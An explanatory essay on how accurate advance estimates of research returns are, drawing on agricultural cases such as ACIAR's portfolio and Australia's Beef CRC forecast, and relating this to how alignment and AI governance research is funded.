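# How reliable are advance estimates of research payoff, and what this means for alignment funding

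## What an advance estimate of research payoff is and how it can be checked

An advance estimate of research payoff is a forecast, made at or before the time of funding, of what a piece of research will return. Governments and foundations use these estimates to choose between proposals and set budgets. The clearest accounts of the method come from agricultural economics. In *Evaluating Returns to Agricultural Research*, Norton and Davis (1981) sorted the studies into four groups: scoring models, benefit-cost analyses, simulations, and mathematical programs that search for the best mix of projects. Economists call an advance estimate "ex ante" and a later assessment "ex post". The ex post figure, or realized return, is what evaluators judge the research to have returned once people are using its results.

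Funders have to commit money before anyone knows what the research will find. *A Simplified Benefit-Cost Calculator to Foster Research Evaluation and Monitoring* (White 1999) describes a twelve-person committee at Australia's Wool R&D Corporation in the 1980s that had to rate about 220 proposals in a funding cycle and intended to fund about half. In 2026 the foundation Coefficient Giving approved $10 million toward an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety, twelve days after the first conversation about it. The economist Ruttan argued in a 1982 passage, quoted in *Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology*, that any such decision involves judging both how far research on the problem could advance knowledge and what success would be worth to society. A committee that gives a proposal four out of five has made both judgments without leaving anything that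 someone could check.

### Building the estimate

The standard estimate is a product. Start with the probability that the research succeeds. Multiply it by what one user gains in a year, by the number of possible users, and by the fraction of them who adopt the result, then add up the years of use, counting distant years for less. Keep only the share of the benefit that is due to the funder, and divide by the cost:

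$$\text{benefit-cost ratio} = \frac{p \cdot s \cdot \sum_t b\,N\,a_t/(1+r)^t}{\sum_t C_t/(1+r)^t}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of success, $s$ the funder's share, $b$ the yearly benefit per user (or per hectare, or per patient), $N$ the number of potential users, $a_t$ the fraction using the result in year $t$, $C_t$ the cost in that year, and $r$ the discount rate.

White has a small example. A new crop variety brings growers an extra $10 per hectare, and at most they will plant it on 10,000 hectares, so at full adoption it is worth $100,000 a year. The research costs $300,000 over four years. Adoption climbs from zero in year 5 to its maximum in year 10 and stays there until year 20. Without discounting, the benefits add up to $1.3 million, more than four times the cost. At a discount rate of 8% they shrink to roughly $465,000, while the costs, which come early, only shrink to about $255,000.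 That makes a ratio of about 1.8. (White gets 1.84 from the yearly series and 1.88 from a shortcut with lookup tables.)

So far the variety is certain to work and the project takes credit for all of it. Put the probability of success at 60% instead, and the ratio drops to 1.1. Now suppose that another breeder would have released an equally good variety five years later anyway. What would have happened without the funding is the counterfactual, and in this case it means that the funder has bought a five-year head start and not a variety. Marshall and Brennan (2001), in *Issues in benefit-cost analysis of agricultural research projects*, propose a default treatment in which the whole stream of benefits would arrive $L$ years later without the project. The share of the benefits that the project can claim is then

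$$s = 1 - \frac{1}{(1+r)^L}$$

which for five years at 8% is 0.32. The ratio is now 0.35. A project that was going to return nearly double its cost loses about two thirds of it, and nothing about the variety itself has changed.

The figure of 0.35 applies when the other breeder continues the work after the project starts. If that breeder stops, society also saves the breeder's costs. In Marshall and Brennan's default case, costs and benefits shrink in the same proportion, so the ratio doesn't change and only the net gain gets smaller. Rival work is fairly common. Between 1980 and 1994, varieties from breeding programs in other states took up on average 44% of the wheat area in Australia's mainland states, although each state had its own program. Even so, Marshall and Brennan complain that analysts have often left the counterfactual unspecified.

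The share $s$ also has to account for other funders' spending. A single project rarely produces something a farmer can plant. It usually adds knowledge that follow-up research turns into a product, so the analyst must either count the follow-up costs too or credit the project with only part of the benefit. Many of these inputs come from the project's proponents, who know more than the analyst does and have a reason to skew the numbers. White calls the effort of doing the arithmetic trivial compared with the work of finding the inputs.

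### Ratio and rate of return

The benefit-cost ratio is discounted benefits divided by discounted costs, so its value depends on the discount rate the analyst picks. The internal rate of return (IRR) avoids that choice by solving for the rate at which benefits exactly equal costs. With $B_t$ for the benefits in year $t$, it is the rate that satisfies

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \frac{B_t - C_t}{(1+\text{IRR})^t} = 0$$

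One might expect the two measures to agree on which project is better. They need not:

| Project | Cost now | Payoff | IRR | Benefit-cost ratio at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 150 after 1 year | 50% | 1.43 |
| B | 100 | 800 after 15 years | about 15% | about 3.85 |

A has a much higher rate of return, but B has a much higher ratio. Which project is better depends on what the funder can earn on A's 150 over the remaining fourteen years. At 5% a year, it grows to about 297, well short of B's 800. To match B, the funder would have to earn about 12.7% a year, which is also the discount rate at which the two ratios are equal. Anyone who ranks the projects by IRR in effect assumes that the 150 can keep earning 50%.

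Norton and Alwang, in *The Role of Impact Assessment in Evaluating Agricultural R&D*, therefore treat IRRs as rough approximations. They cite a recalculation by Rao, Hurley and Pardey, in which the average return across a large set of agricultural research studies fell from 33% to 12% when reinvestment was assumed to earn 3%. A very high return on a small project may also fall if the project is scaled up. Published returns to research are very often IRRs, so a reported return of 50% is weak evidence that a project did more good than one with a reported 15%.

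### Level, ranking and decision

Advance estimates can be judged on whether their level is right, whether they rank projects correctly, and whether they lead to the right funding decisions. They can be right in one of these respects and wrong in another. Suppose a funder estimates ratios of 8, 4 and 1.5 for three projects, and the realized ratios are 4, 2 and 0.75. Every estimate is twice the realized ratio, but the ranking is correct. The funder was right to fund the first two projects and wrong to fund the third. If the estimates were instead 2, 3 and 4 and the realized ratios 4, 3 and 2, the average estimate would be exactly right and the ranking would be reversed, but funding all three would still be correct.

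Ranking projects matters more when their payoffs are more unequal. White imagines 100 preliminary proposals, money for 20, and two rounds of selection, each with a 70% chance of identifying a top project. About 10 of the best 20 get through, compared with 4 in a lottery. If top projects return twice as much as the others, this process yields 75% of the maximum return and the lottery yields 60%, a modest gain for the effort of reviewing. But White also mentions studies in which the top fifth of projects produced 80% of the benefits. Under that pattern, the same process would yield about 53% of the maximum and the lottery only 25%.

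An estimate of research payoff can be far off and still lead to the right funding decision. Scobie (1984), in *Investment in Agricultural Research*, considers a mechanical harvester that would take ten years to develop and would cut harvesting costs from $78 to $18 a ton on a crop of 23,000 tons. Discounted at 6%, the savings are worth about $5 million today, so no one should pay more than that for the research, even if success were certain. If the research costs $1 million, it is still worth funding when the analyst has overstated the savings by a factor of four, but if it costs $4 million, a much smaller overstatement would make funding it a mistake.

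Errors in level can be bias or spread. Bias is error in one direction on average, and spread is how far individual estimates miss in either direction. A funder who learns that estimates average twice the actual payoff can halve them. Spread can't be corrected so simply, and it makes the proposal with the highest estimate especially likely to fall short of that estimate.

Research makes spread hard to judge, because most projects return nothing. Norton and Alwang describe the return on a whole program as an average over many zeros, some modest gains and a few enormous ones. Take a project with a 10% chance of producing $10 million, another of Scobie's examples. Its expected benefit is $1 million, and that is the one result it will never produce. Nine times in ten the estimate will look absurdly high, and the tenth time absurdly low, even if every input was correct. So a comparison of one forecast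 with one outcome says very little, and a useful check needs a whole set of projects, failures included. (Scobie adds that a planner may well prefer a 50% chance of $2 million, which has the same expected value. That is a preference about risk and not an error.)

When forecasters state probabilities, one can also check whether they are well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the things they call 70% likely happen. This takes more cases than people tend to expect. If twenty independent projects each have a 10% chance of success, all of them will fail about one time in eight, and a reviewer who correctly gave each one 10% would then look overoptimistic.

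### Why checks are rare

Often there is no forecast to check. *Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology* reports that formal methods of setting research priorities are expensive and slow, and that research organizations use them only occasionally. Scobie estimated that fully simulating the returns to one project could take one or two years of a skilled analyst's time, and the decision might already have been made by then. Most forecasts that do exist stay in internal reports because, according to Norton and Alwang, journals seldom publish speculation.

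Checking an advance estimate also takes a long time. Marshall and Brennan cite evidence that productivity gains from Australian crop and livestock research came at least ten years after the spending, and the benefits in White's example run to year 20. Evaluators who want to be useful to managers can't wait that long. Maredia, Byerlee and Anderson (2000), in *Ex Post Evaluation of Economic Impacts of Agricultural Research Programs*, advise them to study technologies from the last five to ten years, even though this means projecting future adoption. The realized return is then partly a forecast too. For example, a 2008 study of improved bean varieties in Africa estimated benefits of $200 million on a research investment of $16 million, including benefits projected up to 2015. If the later study takes its adoption curve or its counterfactual from the original estimate, the two can agree and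 both be wrong.

The projects that get revisited are also a skewed sample, because evaluators return to successes more often than to failures, and rejected proposals usually have no realized return to measure. Evaluators can't tell from the funded projects alone whether the rejected ones would have done better, so they can check only part of the ranking.

### Alignment and AI governance research

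Alignment research is technical work to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and to keep them under human oversight. AI governance research deals with the laws, standards and institutions that shape how companies build AI and how people use it. Philanthropists pay for much of both. The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and were on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (Coefficient Giving, 2026). Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists expected 2026 totals for other funders, many of them best guesses: $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation,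 $200 million through the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, $100 million each from Macroscopic and the Astralis Foundation, and $64 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Governments and AI companies also contribute. The Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, has £27 million from a coalition that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and chose its first 60 grants from more than 800 applications (UK AISI, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*). For governance research, the Astralis Foundation offered about $10 million for work on what countries other than the US and China can do (*Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, 2026). Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projected about $40 billion a year of new American philanthropy for all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI went public (Stan, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the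 AI IPOs*, 2026), and Anthropic has since gone public. The people who vet the projects are scarcer than the money. Each new hire on Coefficient's AI teams would probably move more than $30 million in their first year, according to its recruiting post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. They will have little evidence to guide them if the grant platform Lightcone Commons is right that there are "very few reliable proxies" for telling good grants from bad ones.

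## Agricultural research: how solid the realized returns are

Agriculture has the longest record of measured returns to research. Economists began estimating them in earnest in the 1950s and have since produced hundreds of studies, so agriculture is the obvious field in which to check advance estimates. But checking an advance estimate requires an accurate realized return, and some of the published returns can't be right.

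### Rates of return across hundreds of studies

In *Research returns redux*, Alston, Marra and colleagues (2000) collected 1,821 estimates of returns from 289 studies. After they dropped outliers and incomplete entries, the remaining 1,128 estimates averaged 65% a year. That average is a poor summary, because the median was 42%, the most common value was 28%, and the range ran from a total loss to 910%. Two of the discarded estimates were above 450,000% a year. Alston and colleagues note that at 700,000% a year, one dollar would grow to $343 billion in three years.

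A 50% annual return is ordinary in this literature but looks strange as compound growth. The United States spent $1.21 billion on public agricultural research in 1980. At 50% a year, that sum would have grown to about $6 trillion by 2000, or 70 years' worth of agricultural GDP. At 8%, it would have grown to $6 billion, which Alston and colleagues consider more plausible and still a good investment. The problem is again that the internal rate of return assumes benefits are reinvested at the same rate, and farmers and consumers have nowhere to earn 50% on theirs.

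Rao, Hurley and Pardey (2020), in *Recalibrating the reported returns to agricultural R&D*, removed that assumption. The median of 2,627 published internal rates of return was 37.5% a year. They then worked out 2,126 benefit-cost ratios, with a discount rate of 10% and a period of 30 years throughout, and the median ratio was 5.4. To turn a ratio (BCR) back into a yearly return, one can assume that benefits earn only the discount rate $r$ once they arrive. Over $T$ years this gives a modified internal rate of return (MIRR):

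$$1 + \text{MIRR} = (1+r)\cdot \text{BCR}^{1/T}$$

A ratio of 5.4 gives 16.4% a year, which is also the median that Rao and colleagues report. Over 30 years, a dollar grows to about $14,000 at 37.5% a year, but to about $95 at 16.4%. A ratio of 5.4 after a fairly demanding discount is very good but not extraordinary. The two measures rank projects in this literature quite differently, even when the projects are grouped by commodity or region.

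Alston and colleagues converted 65 published benefit-cost ratios into rates of return, which came out 163 percentage points higher than comparable rates that studies had reported directly. Part of the gap may come from the conversion, which assumed that benefits never end. But Alston and colleagues also suspect that analysts try less hard to bring down an absurd ratio because it is harder to spot than an absurd rate.

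And neither measure helps if the benefits and costs that go into it are wrong. Alston and colleagues ran a regression to find out why the estimates differ so much. Estimates for single projects were 41 points higher than those for whole research programs and 69 points higher than those for whole institutions, probably because evaluators of single projects choose impressive ones. Studies that counted the cost of extension (the work of bringing results to farmers) along with the cost of research reported returns 34 points lower than studies of research alone. Statistical studies that allowed less than 15 years for the effects of research came out 38 points higher, since a model that leaves out the later years assigns too much of the gain to the early ones. Many studies also credited local public research with all the productivity growth in an industry, although some of it came from private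 companies or from research elsewhere. Only 14% of the studies allowed for results from other places. (Allowing for them made no clear difference in the regression, which explained only about a third of the variation overall.)

Researchers who evaluated their own work gave estimates 22 points lower than outsiders did, though one might expect theirs to be higher. They may have had better data, or they may have kept their estimates low so that people would believe them. The paper retells a story about James Wilson, a US Secretary of Agriculture in the early twentieth century, whose staff calculated that each dollar of research was bringing in nearly a thousand dollars a year. Wilson told them to cut the figure to $500 because the public and Congress would not believe a higher one.

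In the regression, later estimates were 18 percentage points higher than advance estimates, other things being equal, which fits the suspicion that evaluators look back mainly at successful projects. But the raw average was higher for the advance estimates, at 86% compared with 59% for the rest. Because the two groups contain different projects, neither comparison can show whether the forecasts were too high or too low. That requires a forecast and a later estimate of the same research, which exist for Australian beef cattle genetics.

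### How reviewers graded ACIAR's benefits

The Australian Centre for International Agricultural Research (ACIAR), a government agency, has funded joint projects between Australian scientists and scientists in developing countries since 1982. It regularly hires outside economists to estimate what its projects have returned. *Review of the returns to ACIAR's bilateral R&D investments* (Raitzer and Lindner 2005) reports that ACIAR at first mostly gave them projects it already regarded as "success stories". It later tried to answer the charge of cherry-picking by commissioning studies of whole clusters of projects and choosing a few at random.

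Lindner, McLeod and Mullen (2013), in *Returns to ACIAR's investment in bilateral agricultural research*, examined 27 of these assessments, covering 103 projects. They divided the benefits into 38 streams, each being the gains over time from one innovation or a group of related ones. Two reviewers graded how credibly the assessors had estimated each stream.

A stream was "conceivable" if the assessment explained its assumptions and methods, made no critical error, showed that the research had produced something ready to use, and described how people would come to use it. All 38 passed. To be "plausible", the assessment also had to compare the outcome with a clear and plausible counterfactual and support its figures for uptake and the fall in production costs with evidence or explicit reasoning. Three streams failed this test. The reviewers then scored the other 35 from 0 to 3. Evidence for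 past uptake, future uptake and the cost reduction made up 75% of the score, the argument for the counterfactual 10%, and the treatment of research costs, the economic method and the general quality of the analysis the remaining 15%. Seven more streams scored too low to be plausible. Of the remaining 28, 15 scored at least 2.5 and were rated "convincing", the top grade.

These weights penalize a poorly supported counterfactual only lightly. An assessment that named a plausible counterfactual but gave no argument for it could still score 2.7 if everything else was perfect, and so count as convincing. Yet in White's crop example, accounting for a rival breeder five years behind removed two thirds of the project's benefits. A good grade also doesn't mean a large benefit. One of the streams rated convincing is for grain drying in the Philippines, where the assessors showed that the benefit was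 zero.

### Proven benefits against total spending

The 103 projects cost ACIAR and its partners A$448 million in 2012 dollars, and the convincing benefit streams were worth A$22,995 million, or 51 times as much. That ratio is weak evidence about agricultural research in general, because the assessors mostly chose projects they expected to have succeeded. For a stricter test, Lindner and colleagues credited ACIAR with a share of each stream equal to its share of the costs, and compared the total with the A$2,517 million it had spent on all joint projects since 1982. Only 6% of that money had gone to the assessed projects, and they counted the other 94% as a cost with no benefit.

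| Grade | Streams | Benefits credited to ACIAR (A$ million) | Ratio to all spending | Ratio with realized benefits only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceivable | 38 | 13,195 | 5.2 | 1.1 |
| Plausible | 28 | 10,771 | 4.3 | 1.0 |
| Convincing | 15 | 10,098 | 4.0 | 0.9 |

Choosing successes to assess can't inflate the ratio in this comparison, because the total cost already includes the unassessed projects. Any of those that succeeded would make the true ratio higher, so the calculated ratio is a lower bound. An unassessed project could also have done harm, for instance by introducing a pest, but Lindner and colleagues think this very unlikely. The lower bound is the best reply to the complaint about cherry-picking, since it shows that a few proven successes can repay a whole portfolio, whatever became of the rest. The assessments also mostly leave out gains in scientific skill, health and the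 environment, which lowers the calculated ratio further.

The bound holds only if the convincing estimates are not too high, and more than three quarters of their value still lay in the future when the assessors wrote. Benefits that were both convincing and already realized came to A$2,358 million, or 94 cents for each dollar spent. Raitzer and Lindner found much the same in 2005 with an earlier set of 29 assessments. At their strictest grade, the ratio was 1.31 with projected benefits and 0.84 without. The 94 cents is surely too low by now, since it excludes benefits that arrived after each assessment. But the ratio of 4 is largely a forecast, which is a problem when it is used to judge the accuracy of other forecasts.

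The latest update, ACIAR (2022), has the same features. It estimates a return of 43 to 1 on the assessed projects, which account for about a tenth of the agency's spending. Even if every other project had yielded nothing, the return on the whole portfolio would be a little over 4 to 1. Some of the benefits it counts are expected as late as 2039. The agency acknowledges that its assessors generally picked projects that they expected to have produced benefits and for which they could get data.

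### A few projects carry the rest

Nearly all the convincing benefits came from three clusters of projects. The largest adapted Australian hardwoods to pulpwood plantations in Indonesia, and also developed a way to grow sandalwood on plantations in Australia. Another improved the breeding and feeding of pigs in Vietnam, where most households keep a few. The third found new ways to protect stored grain in the Philippines from insects that had become resistant to the usual pesticide. Together they account for 96% of the convincing benefits, and the forestry cluster alone for 62%. (The review's text gives 93% for the three, but the amounts in its own table add up to 96%.)

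The lower bound therefore depends on very few estimates. Without the forestry cluster, the ratio of convincing benefits to total spending drops from 4.0 to about 1.75. Without all three, the other ten convincing streams return only about 20 cents per dollar of total spending. Benefits were still concentrated in ACIAR's 2022 figures, where ten assessments account for about 80% of the measured total.

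ACIAR had the forestry and grain projects assessed either through random selection or because Indonesia had received few assessments, not because it expected them to be its biggest successes. Lindner and colleagues call the size of their payoffs surprising, so there may be other large successes among the projects that nobody has assessed. It also means that ACIAR had not recognized two of its three best investments even after the research was done. That makes it less likely that ACIAR could recognize such projects beforehand, and the review finds no method for doing so.

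The pig project shows how much estimates of a realized return can change. A 2001 assessment put ACIAR's share of the benefits at A$475 million in 2012 dollars, and a 2008 assessment put it at A$2,093 million, more than four times as much. The review that covered both estimates gave them its top grade. Part of the increase may come from a change in method, since earlier assessments tended to count 30 years of benefits and later ones often counted them indefinitely. An initial forecast of A$2 billion would have looked far too high when checked against the first assessment, but accurate when checked against the second.

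### Adoption

The three clusters paid off because people took up their results on a huge scale, but most projects' results are never used that widely. Pearce (2010), in *Lessons learned from past ACIAR impact assessments, adoption studies and experience*, summarized seven rounds of follow-up studies of ACIAR projects, done three to four years after the projects ended. In 33% of cases, both the initial users and the final users, such as farmers, were making considerable use of the results. In another 22%, the initial users were making considerable use of them, but hardly any final users were. In 33%, the initial users had made some use of the results and the final users had made none, and in 12% nobody had used them. So in 45% of cases the results had not reached the final users, though some may have reached them later.

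Pearce gives no forecast adoption rates to compare with these, but the case histories suggest that planners often took adoption for granted. The grain dryers in the Philippines were technically better than what traders already had, but nobody adopted them because the way the local grain trade worked made them unprofitable. In India, farmers took up a project's methods for controlling peanut pests largely because a charity happened to be interested in the results and promoted them. According to a review of ACIAR's fruit-fly research that Pearce quotes, projects often start with too little attention to what adoption will require.

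Adoption doesn't guarantee a benefit either. In Papua New Guinea, a project on the barramundi fishery led to a management plan that became law, and the follow-up study gave the project the highest grade for adoption. A later economic assessment found that its benefits were zero or negative, because conditions in the fishery had changed and nobody enforced the rules. Even without these problems, the fishery was too small to repay the cost of the research, and someone could have worked that out before the project began.

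The timing of adoption matters as much as its extent. Pearce varied the inputs for an illustrative project and found that its value was most sensitive to the number of years until adoption reached half its maximum, ahead of the cost reduction and the maximum itself. The years ranged from 1 to 24, and a narrower range would have made them matter less. Because scientific results and adoption are so uncertain at the start, Pearce suggests asking instead how large the improvement would have to be, and how fast and widely it would have to be adopted, for the project to break even. A planner can then judge whether those figures are believable.

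### How much credit the funder deserves

The lower-bound method deals with the selection of successes, but it doesn't settle how much of each success is due to the funder. Dividing benefits in proportion to costs prevents several funders from claiming the same benefits, but it doesn't establish what would have happened if one of them had stayed out. Most of the 38 benefit streams continue indefinitely, as if no one else would ever have produced the innovation. The assessors cut the benefits short in only two cases, because another funder would have paid for the same work some years later.

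Suppose that every convincing innovation would have arrived ten years later without ACIAR. The agency could then claim 39% of the benefits under Marshall and Brennan's formula, using ACIAR's 5% discount rate, and its benefit-cost ratio would fall from 4.0 to about 1.5. With a five-year delay, the share would be 22% and the ratio just under 0.9. The portfolio breaks even at a delay of about six years. A delay that long seems quite possible for tree breeding in Indonesia, but we can't tell from the assessments.

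Better controls would help with only part of this. Evaluators can measure what a new variety does for a farm by comparing farmers who received it with similar farmers who did not. But they can't tell from such a comparison when the variety would have appeared if one funder had spent its money on something else.

CGIAR, a global network of 15 agricultural research centers, faces the same difficulty on a larger scale. ACIAR cites a median benefit-cost ratio of 10 for studies of the network's research, with results ranging from 1.4 to 200. In 2018, CGIAR's Standing Panel on Impact Assessment asked how to reconcile such high reported returns with the difficulty of rigorously assessing how research affects development. Its note, *Estimating Ex Post Impacts and Rates of Return to International Agricultural Research for Development*, which it offered only as an initial response, updates the rates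 of return, describes the problems with using them to estimate impact, and outlines a different approach. In October 2026, CGIAR was still drafting a plan for documenting the impacts of its whole portfolio, and earlier that year the panel had invited proposals for measuring CGIAR's influence on policy.

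## Beef cattle genetics in Australia: a forecast of 2004 recalculated in 2012

The Cooperative Research Centre for Beef Genetic Technologies, or Beef CRC, was a consortium of 21 institutions that ran from July 2005 to June 2012. Two earlier centers had worked on beef cattle since 1993. This one mainly aimed to find the genes behind traits such as tenderness, fertility and feed efficiency, and to develop DNA tests based on them for choosing breeding cattle. It also worked on herd management and on getting farmers to adopt results faster. When it closed, its economists took the unusual step of rerunning the model they had used in 2004 to forecast its benefits, this time with what they knew in 2012.

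The forecast had been part of the bid for funding. The center would cost A$110 million over seven years. The federal government would pay A$30 million of this, and most of the rest would be contributions in kind from the partners, such as staff, cattle and land. The bidders had to show that this was good value for taxpayers. Griffith (2009), in *Estimating the economic impact of a major beef industry research and development*, describes the calculation, which depends mostly on four inputs:

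| Input | Without the center | With the center |
|---|---|---|
| Potential productivity gain | 5% | 9% |
| Delay until the research is ready to use | 7 years | 5 years |
| Further delay until adoption peaks | 5 years | 2 years |
| Maximum adoption | 25% | 35% |

Griffith worked backward to get the 5%. The industry's productivity had been rising by 1.0 to 1.5% a year, and adoption of new technology was around 25%, so the technology had to be worth about 5% to those who used it. The other 4 points, which Griffith called conservative, came from past successes in cattle breeding and from the expectations of the scientists who would do the work.

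The model converts these inputs into lower production costs and stronger demand for beef. It then calculates new prices and quantities in Australia and its export markets, and adds up producers' and consumers' gains and losses over 25 years, discounted at 4%. With the center, benefits would reach about A$179 million a year in 2012/13 and stay there. Their present value was A$1,930 million, against costs of A$98 million, for a benefit-cost ratio of about 20.

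Griffith also estimated that without the center, many of the same researchers would carry on with less money and produce benefits of A$516 million at a cost of A$58 million. So the center would add A$1,414 million in benefits for an extra A$40 million, a ratio of 35 to 1.

### Credit for earlier research

Bulls that breeders selected with the help of earlier research go on improving a herd slowly for years, so Australian cattle would have kept getting better even if all new research had stopped in 2005. *The Economic, Environmental and Social Benefits to NSW from Investment* (Griffith, Parnell and McKiernan 2006) stated that such gains "cannot be claimed to be benefits of research in the proposed CRC", but the 9% in the model included them.

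The economists found the mistake after the original analysis was published, when they used a more detailed spreadsheet to track genetic gains through the herd. *How Did We Go?* (Griffith, Pollock and Burrow 2013) attributes 2.5 of the 9 percentage points to progress that was already under way. Excluding that progress reduced the benefits by A$477 million and lowered the ratio to 14.8. The correction did not depend on how the research turned out, and a careful reviewer could have found the error in 2004.

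| Calculation | Benefits (A$ million) | Costs (A$ million) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 forecast | 1,930 | 98 | 20.0 |
| 2004 forecast, corrected | 1,453 | 98 | 14.8 |
| 2012, best case | 1,242 | 111 | 11.2 |
| 2012, most likely case | 1,004 | 111 | 9.0 |
| 2012, worst case | 784 | 111 | 7.1 |

The estimated benefits fell by A$926 million from the original forecast to the most likely case in the 2012 recalculation. The bookkeeping error accounted for slightly more than half of that drop.

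### A handful of genes

The rest of the fall came after the center's main scientific assumption failed. In 2004, its scientists expected five to ten DNA markers to explain about half of the genetic variation in most commercially important traits, which would let farmers sort cattle with a simple test. Their evidence was a patent application from the previous center, covering three markers that together explained 6 to 8% of the variation in tenderness. At 2 to 3% per marker, even ten would have explained only about a quarter. For the forecast to hold, the center needed markers at least twice as strong as those, and needed them for most other traits as well.

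The cattle genome sequence became available in 2006 and soon showed that most of these traits depend on a huge number of genes, each with a tiny effect. Measuring such small effects requires many animals with both DNA samples and recorded traits. The center had the largest such collection in the world, but it had only a fraction of the animals it needed.

By the mid-term review of 2007/08, the economists had cut the expected share of variation explained from 50% to "at least" 15%. In 2012 they put it at about 10%, based on the accuracy of the center's DNA-based breeding values, which estimate the genetic merit an animal will pass on. Accuracy here means the correlation between the estimated and true values, and its square is the share of variation explained, so an accuracy of 0.7 corresponds to about half the variation. The accuracies achieved ranged from 0.16 to 0.48, depending on the trait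 and breed, and Griffith and colleagues took 0.3 as the average.

The most likely case assumes that further research would raise this to 0.4. It still has genetics adding only 2 percentage points to productivity, compared with the 4 implied by the 2004 forecast, and adoption peaking after twelve years instead of seven. The case labeled "worst" is the one based on the data in hand, so a ratio below 7.1 was quite possible. Management methods and other non-genetic work did better than planned and made up part of the loss. Genetics supplied 29% of the center's benefits, although the center was founded to do genetics.

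The center still delivered 18 of the 19 products in its business case, so anyone who judged it by its deliverables would have seen a nearly perfect record.

Griffith and colleagues blame the lower benefits mainly on slow progress in genomics, but their tables only partly support this. The most likely case is A$449 million below the corrected forecast, and about A$280 million of that difference is on the demand side, where benefits come from better beef and better access to foreign markets. For 2012 they limited demand-side adoption to 5% of the Japanese, Korean and American markets, because Australia supplies only a small share of the beef eaten in those countries. Slow progress in genomics may explain some of the lost demand-side benefits, since DNA tests were supposed to improve beef quality. But Australia's small market share was known before 2012, so part of the second fall looks like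 another correction to the model.

They also concede that technological risk got too little attention in the business case, which should have included a best and a worst case as well as a single number. It is hard to say how much a range would have helped. Even the best case of 2012 is below the corrected forecast, so a range drawn up in 2004 would have covered it only by including an outcome that the scientists thought unlikely.

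The forecast return of 35 to 1 on the extra money was more useful to the government, but the 2013 paper doesn't update it. The paper's numbers imply that the center added A$488 million of benefits for an extra A$53 million, or about 9 to 1. That ratio is a little low, because the A$516 million expected without the center still includes the genetic progress already under way. Removing that progress here too would cut the A$516 million roughly in half and raise the return to around 14 to 1. Both estimates are less than half the forecast return.

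### The same center at 2.94

A second evaluation of the center produced a benefit-cost ratio of just 2.94. Griffith and Burrow (2014), in *The value of research*, used the Impact Tool, a spreadsheet the federal government required all such centers to fill in. They valued the center's 17 products one by one and counted what users would have to spend as well as the research costs. They discounted at 5% and ended the analysis at 2020/21. This gave benefits of A$353.1 million and costs of A$119.9 million.

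The two results look irreconcilable, but one can account for most of the difference. The published delays are enough to rebuild the first model's benefits year by year. (For the 2004 forecast, this reconstruction gives A$1,929 million, against the published A$1,930 million.) Starting from the most likely case, one can then change one assumption after another:

| Cumulative change | Ratio |
|---|---|
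| Most likely case, 4% discount rate, full 25 years | 9.0 |
| Stop counting benefits after 2020/21 | 4.9 |
| Discount benefits at 5% | 4.4 |
| Use the costs from the Impact Tool | 4.1 |
| Leave out gains to people outside Australia | 2.7 |
| Published Impact Tool result | 2.9 |

The shorter horizon accounts for about two thirds of the gap. Most of the rest comes from foreign producers and consumers, who receive nearly a third of the benefits in the first model. The close agreement between the last two rows is partly luck, since the studies valued the products differently and used prices from different years.

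An early cutoff leaves out benefits, especially for genetics research. Griffith and Burrow expected the center's DNA-based predictions to speed up genetic progress by A$0.39 per cow per year from 2016/17 to 2030/31. If each year's gain adds to the last, a cow is worth an extra 39 cents in the first year and A$5.85 in the fifteenth. The first five years, the only ones that could be included in the Impact Tool, then contain only an eighth of the total before discounting. The tool's estimate of the predictions' value was A$12.4 million. A generation of cattle takes about five years, so a 15-year horizon that starts with the research leaves out most of the benefits a breeding program is meant to produce. A 25-year horizon includes more of them but relies on guesses about the 2020s.

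### What happened after 2012

The 2012 recalculation was itself mostly a forecast. On the model's timeline, less than 3% of the benefits in the most likely case had arrived when the center closed. The three people who wrote it had all worked for the center, Griffith as chief economist, Pollock as impact assessment specialist and Burrow as chief executive. To their credit, they disclosed an error that made their own forecast look worse. At the closing forum, the beef industry heard a milder explanation, reported in *$1b benefit identified as Beef CRC celebrates achievements* (Condon, 2012), that the DNA predictions had taken longer than expected and the missing benefits would probably still come a little later. But about half of those benefits were a bookkeeping error and could never come.

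Two years later, outside consultants Fennessy, Byrne and colleagues (2014) assessed the wider program in *Evaluating the impact of animal genetics and genomics RD&E investment*. They covered the cattle and sheep genetics research that the industry body Meat & Livestock Australia had helped to fund from 2001/02 to 2011/12, including its work with the Beef CRC. For beef they found a ratio of 3.5 after subtracting what would have happened without that body's money, using a 7% discount rate and counting benefits to 2040. The ratio was 4.4 in southern Australia but only 1.0 in the north. They saw no change in the number of cows in recorded breeding herds and so assumed constant adoption, whereas the 2004 forecast had adoption rising from 25% to 35%. Genetic gain in beef cattle had not clearly sped up by 2012 either, but they assumed that beef research takes twelve years to reach commercial herds,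 so it was too early to expect faster gain.

DNA information eventually reached farmers, though in a different form than the planners had imagined. Australian breeders get their breeding values from a national system called BREEDPLAN. Gudex, Millen and colleagues report in *BREEDPLAN* that the system began to blend in DNA information in 2010 and moved in 2017 to a method that analyzes DNA, pedigrees and measurements together. By November 2024, the system held more than a million DNA profiles. The center's records went into this system. In *Beef CRC Genomics Database Annotation*, Connors and Banks (2019) count 4,022 of the center's animals with DNA data in the database used for the new method.

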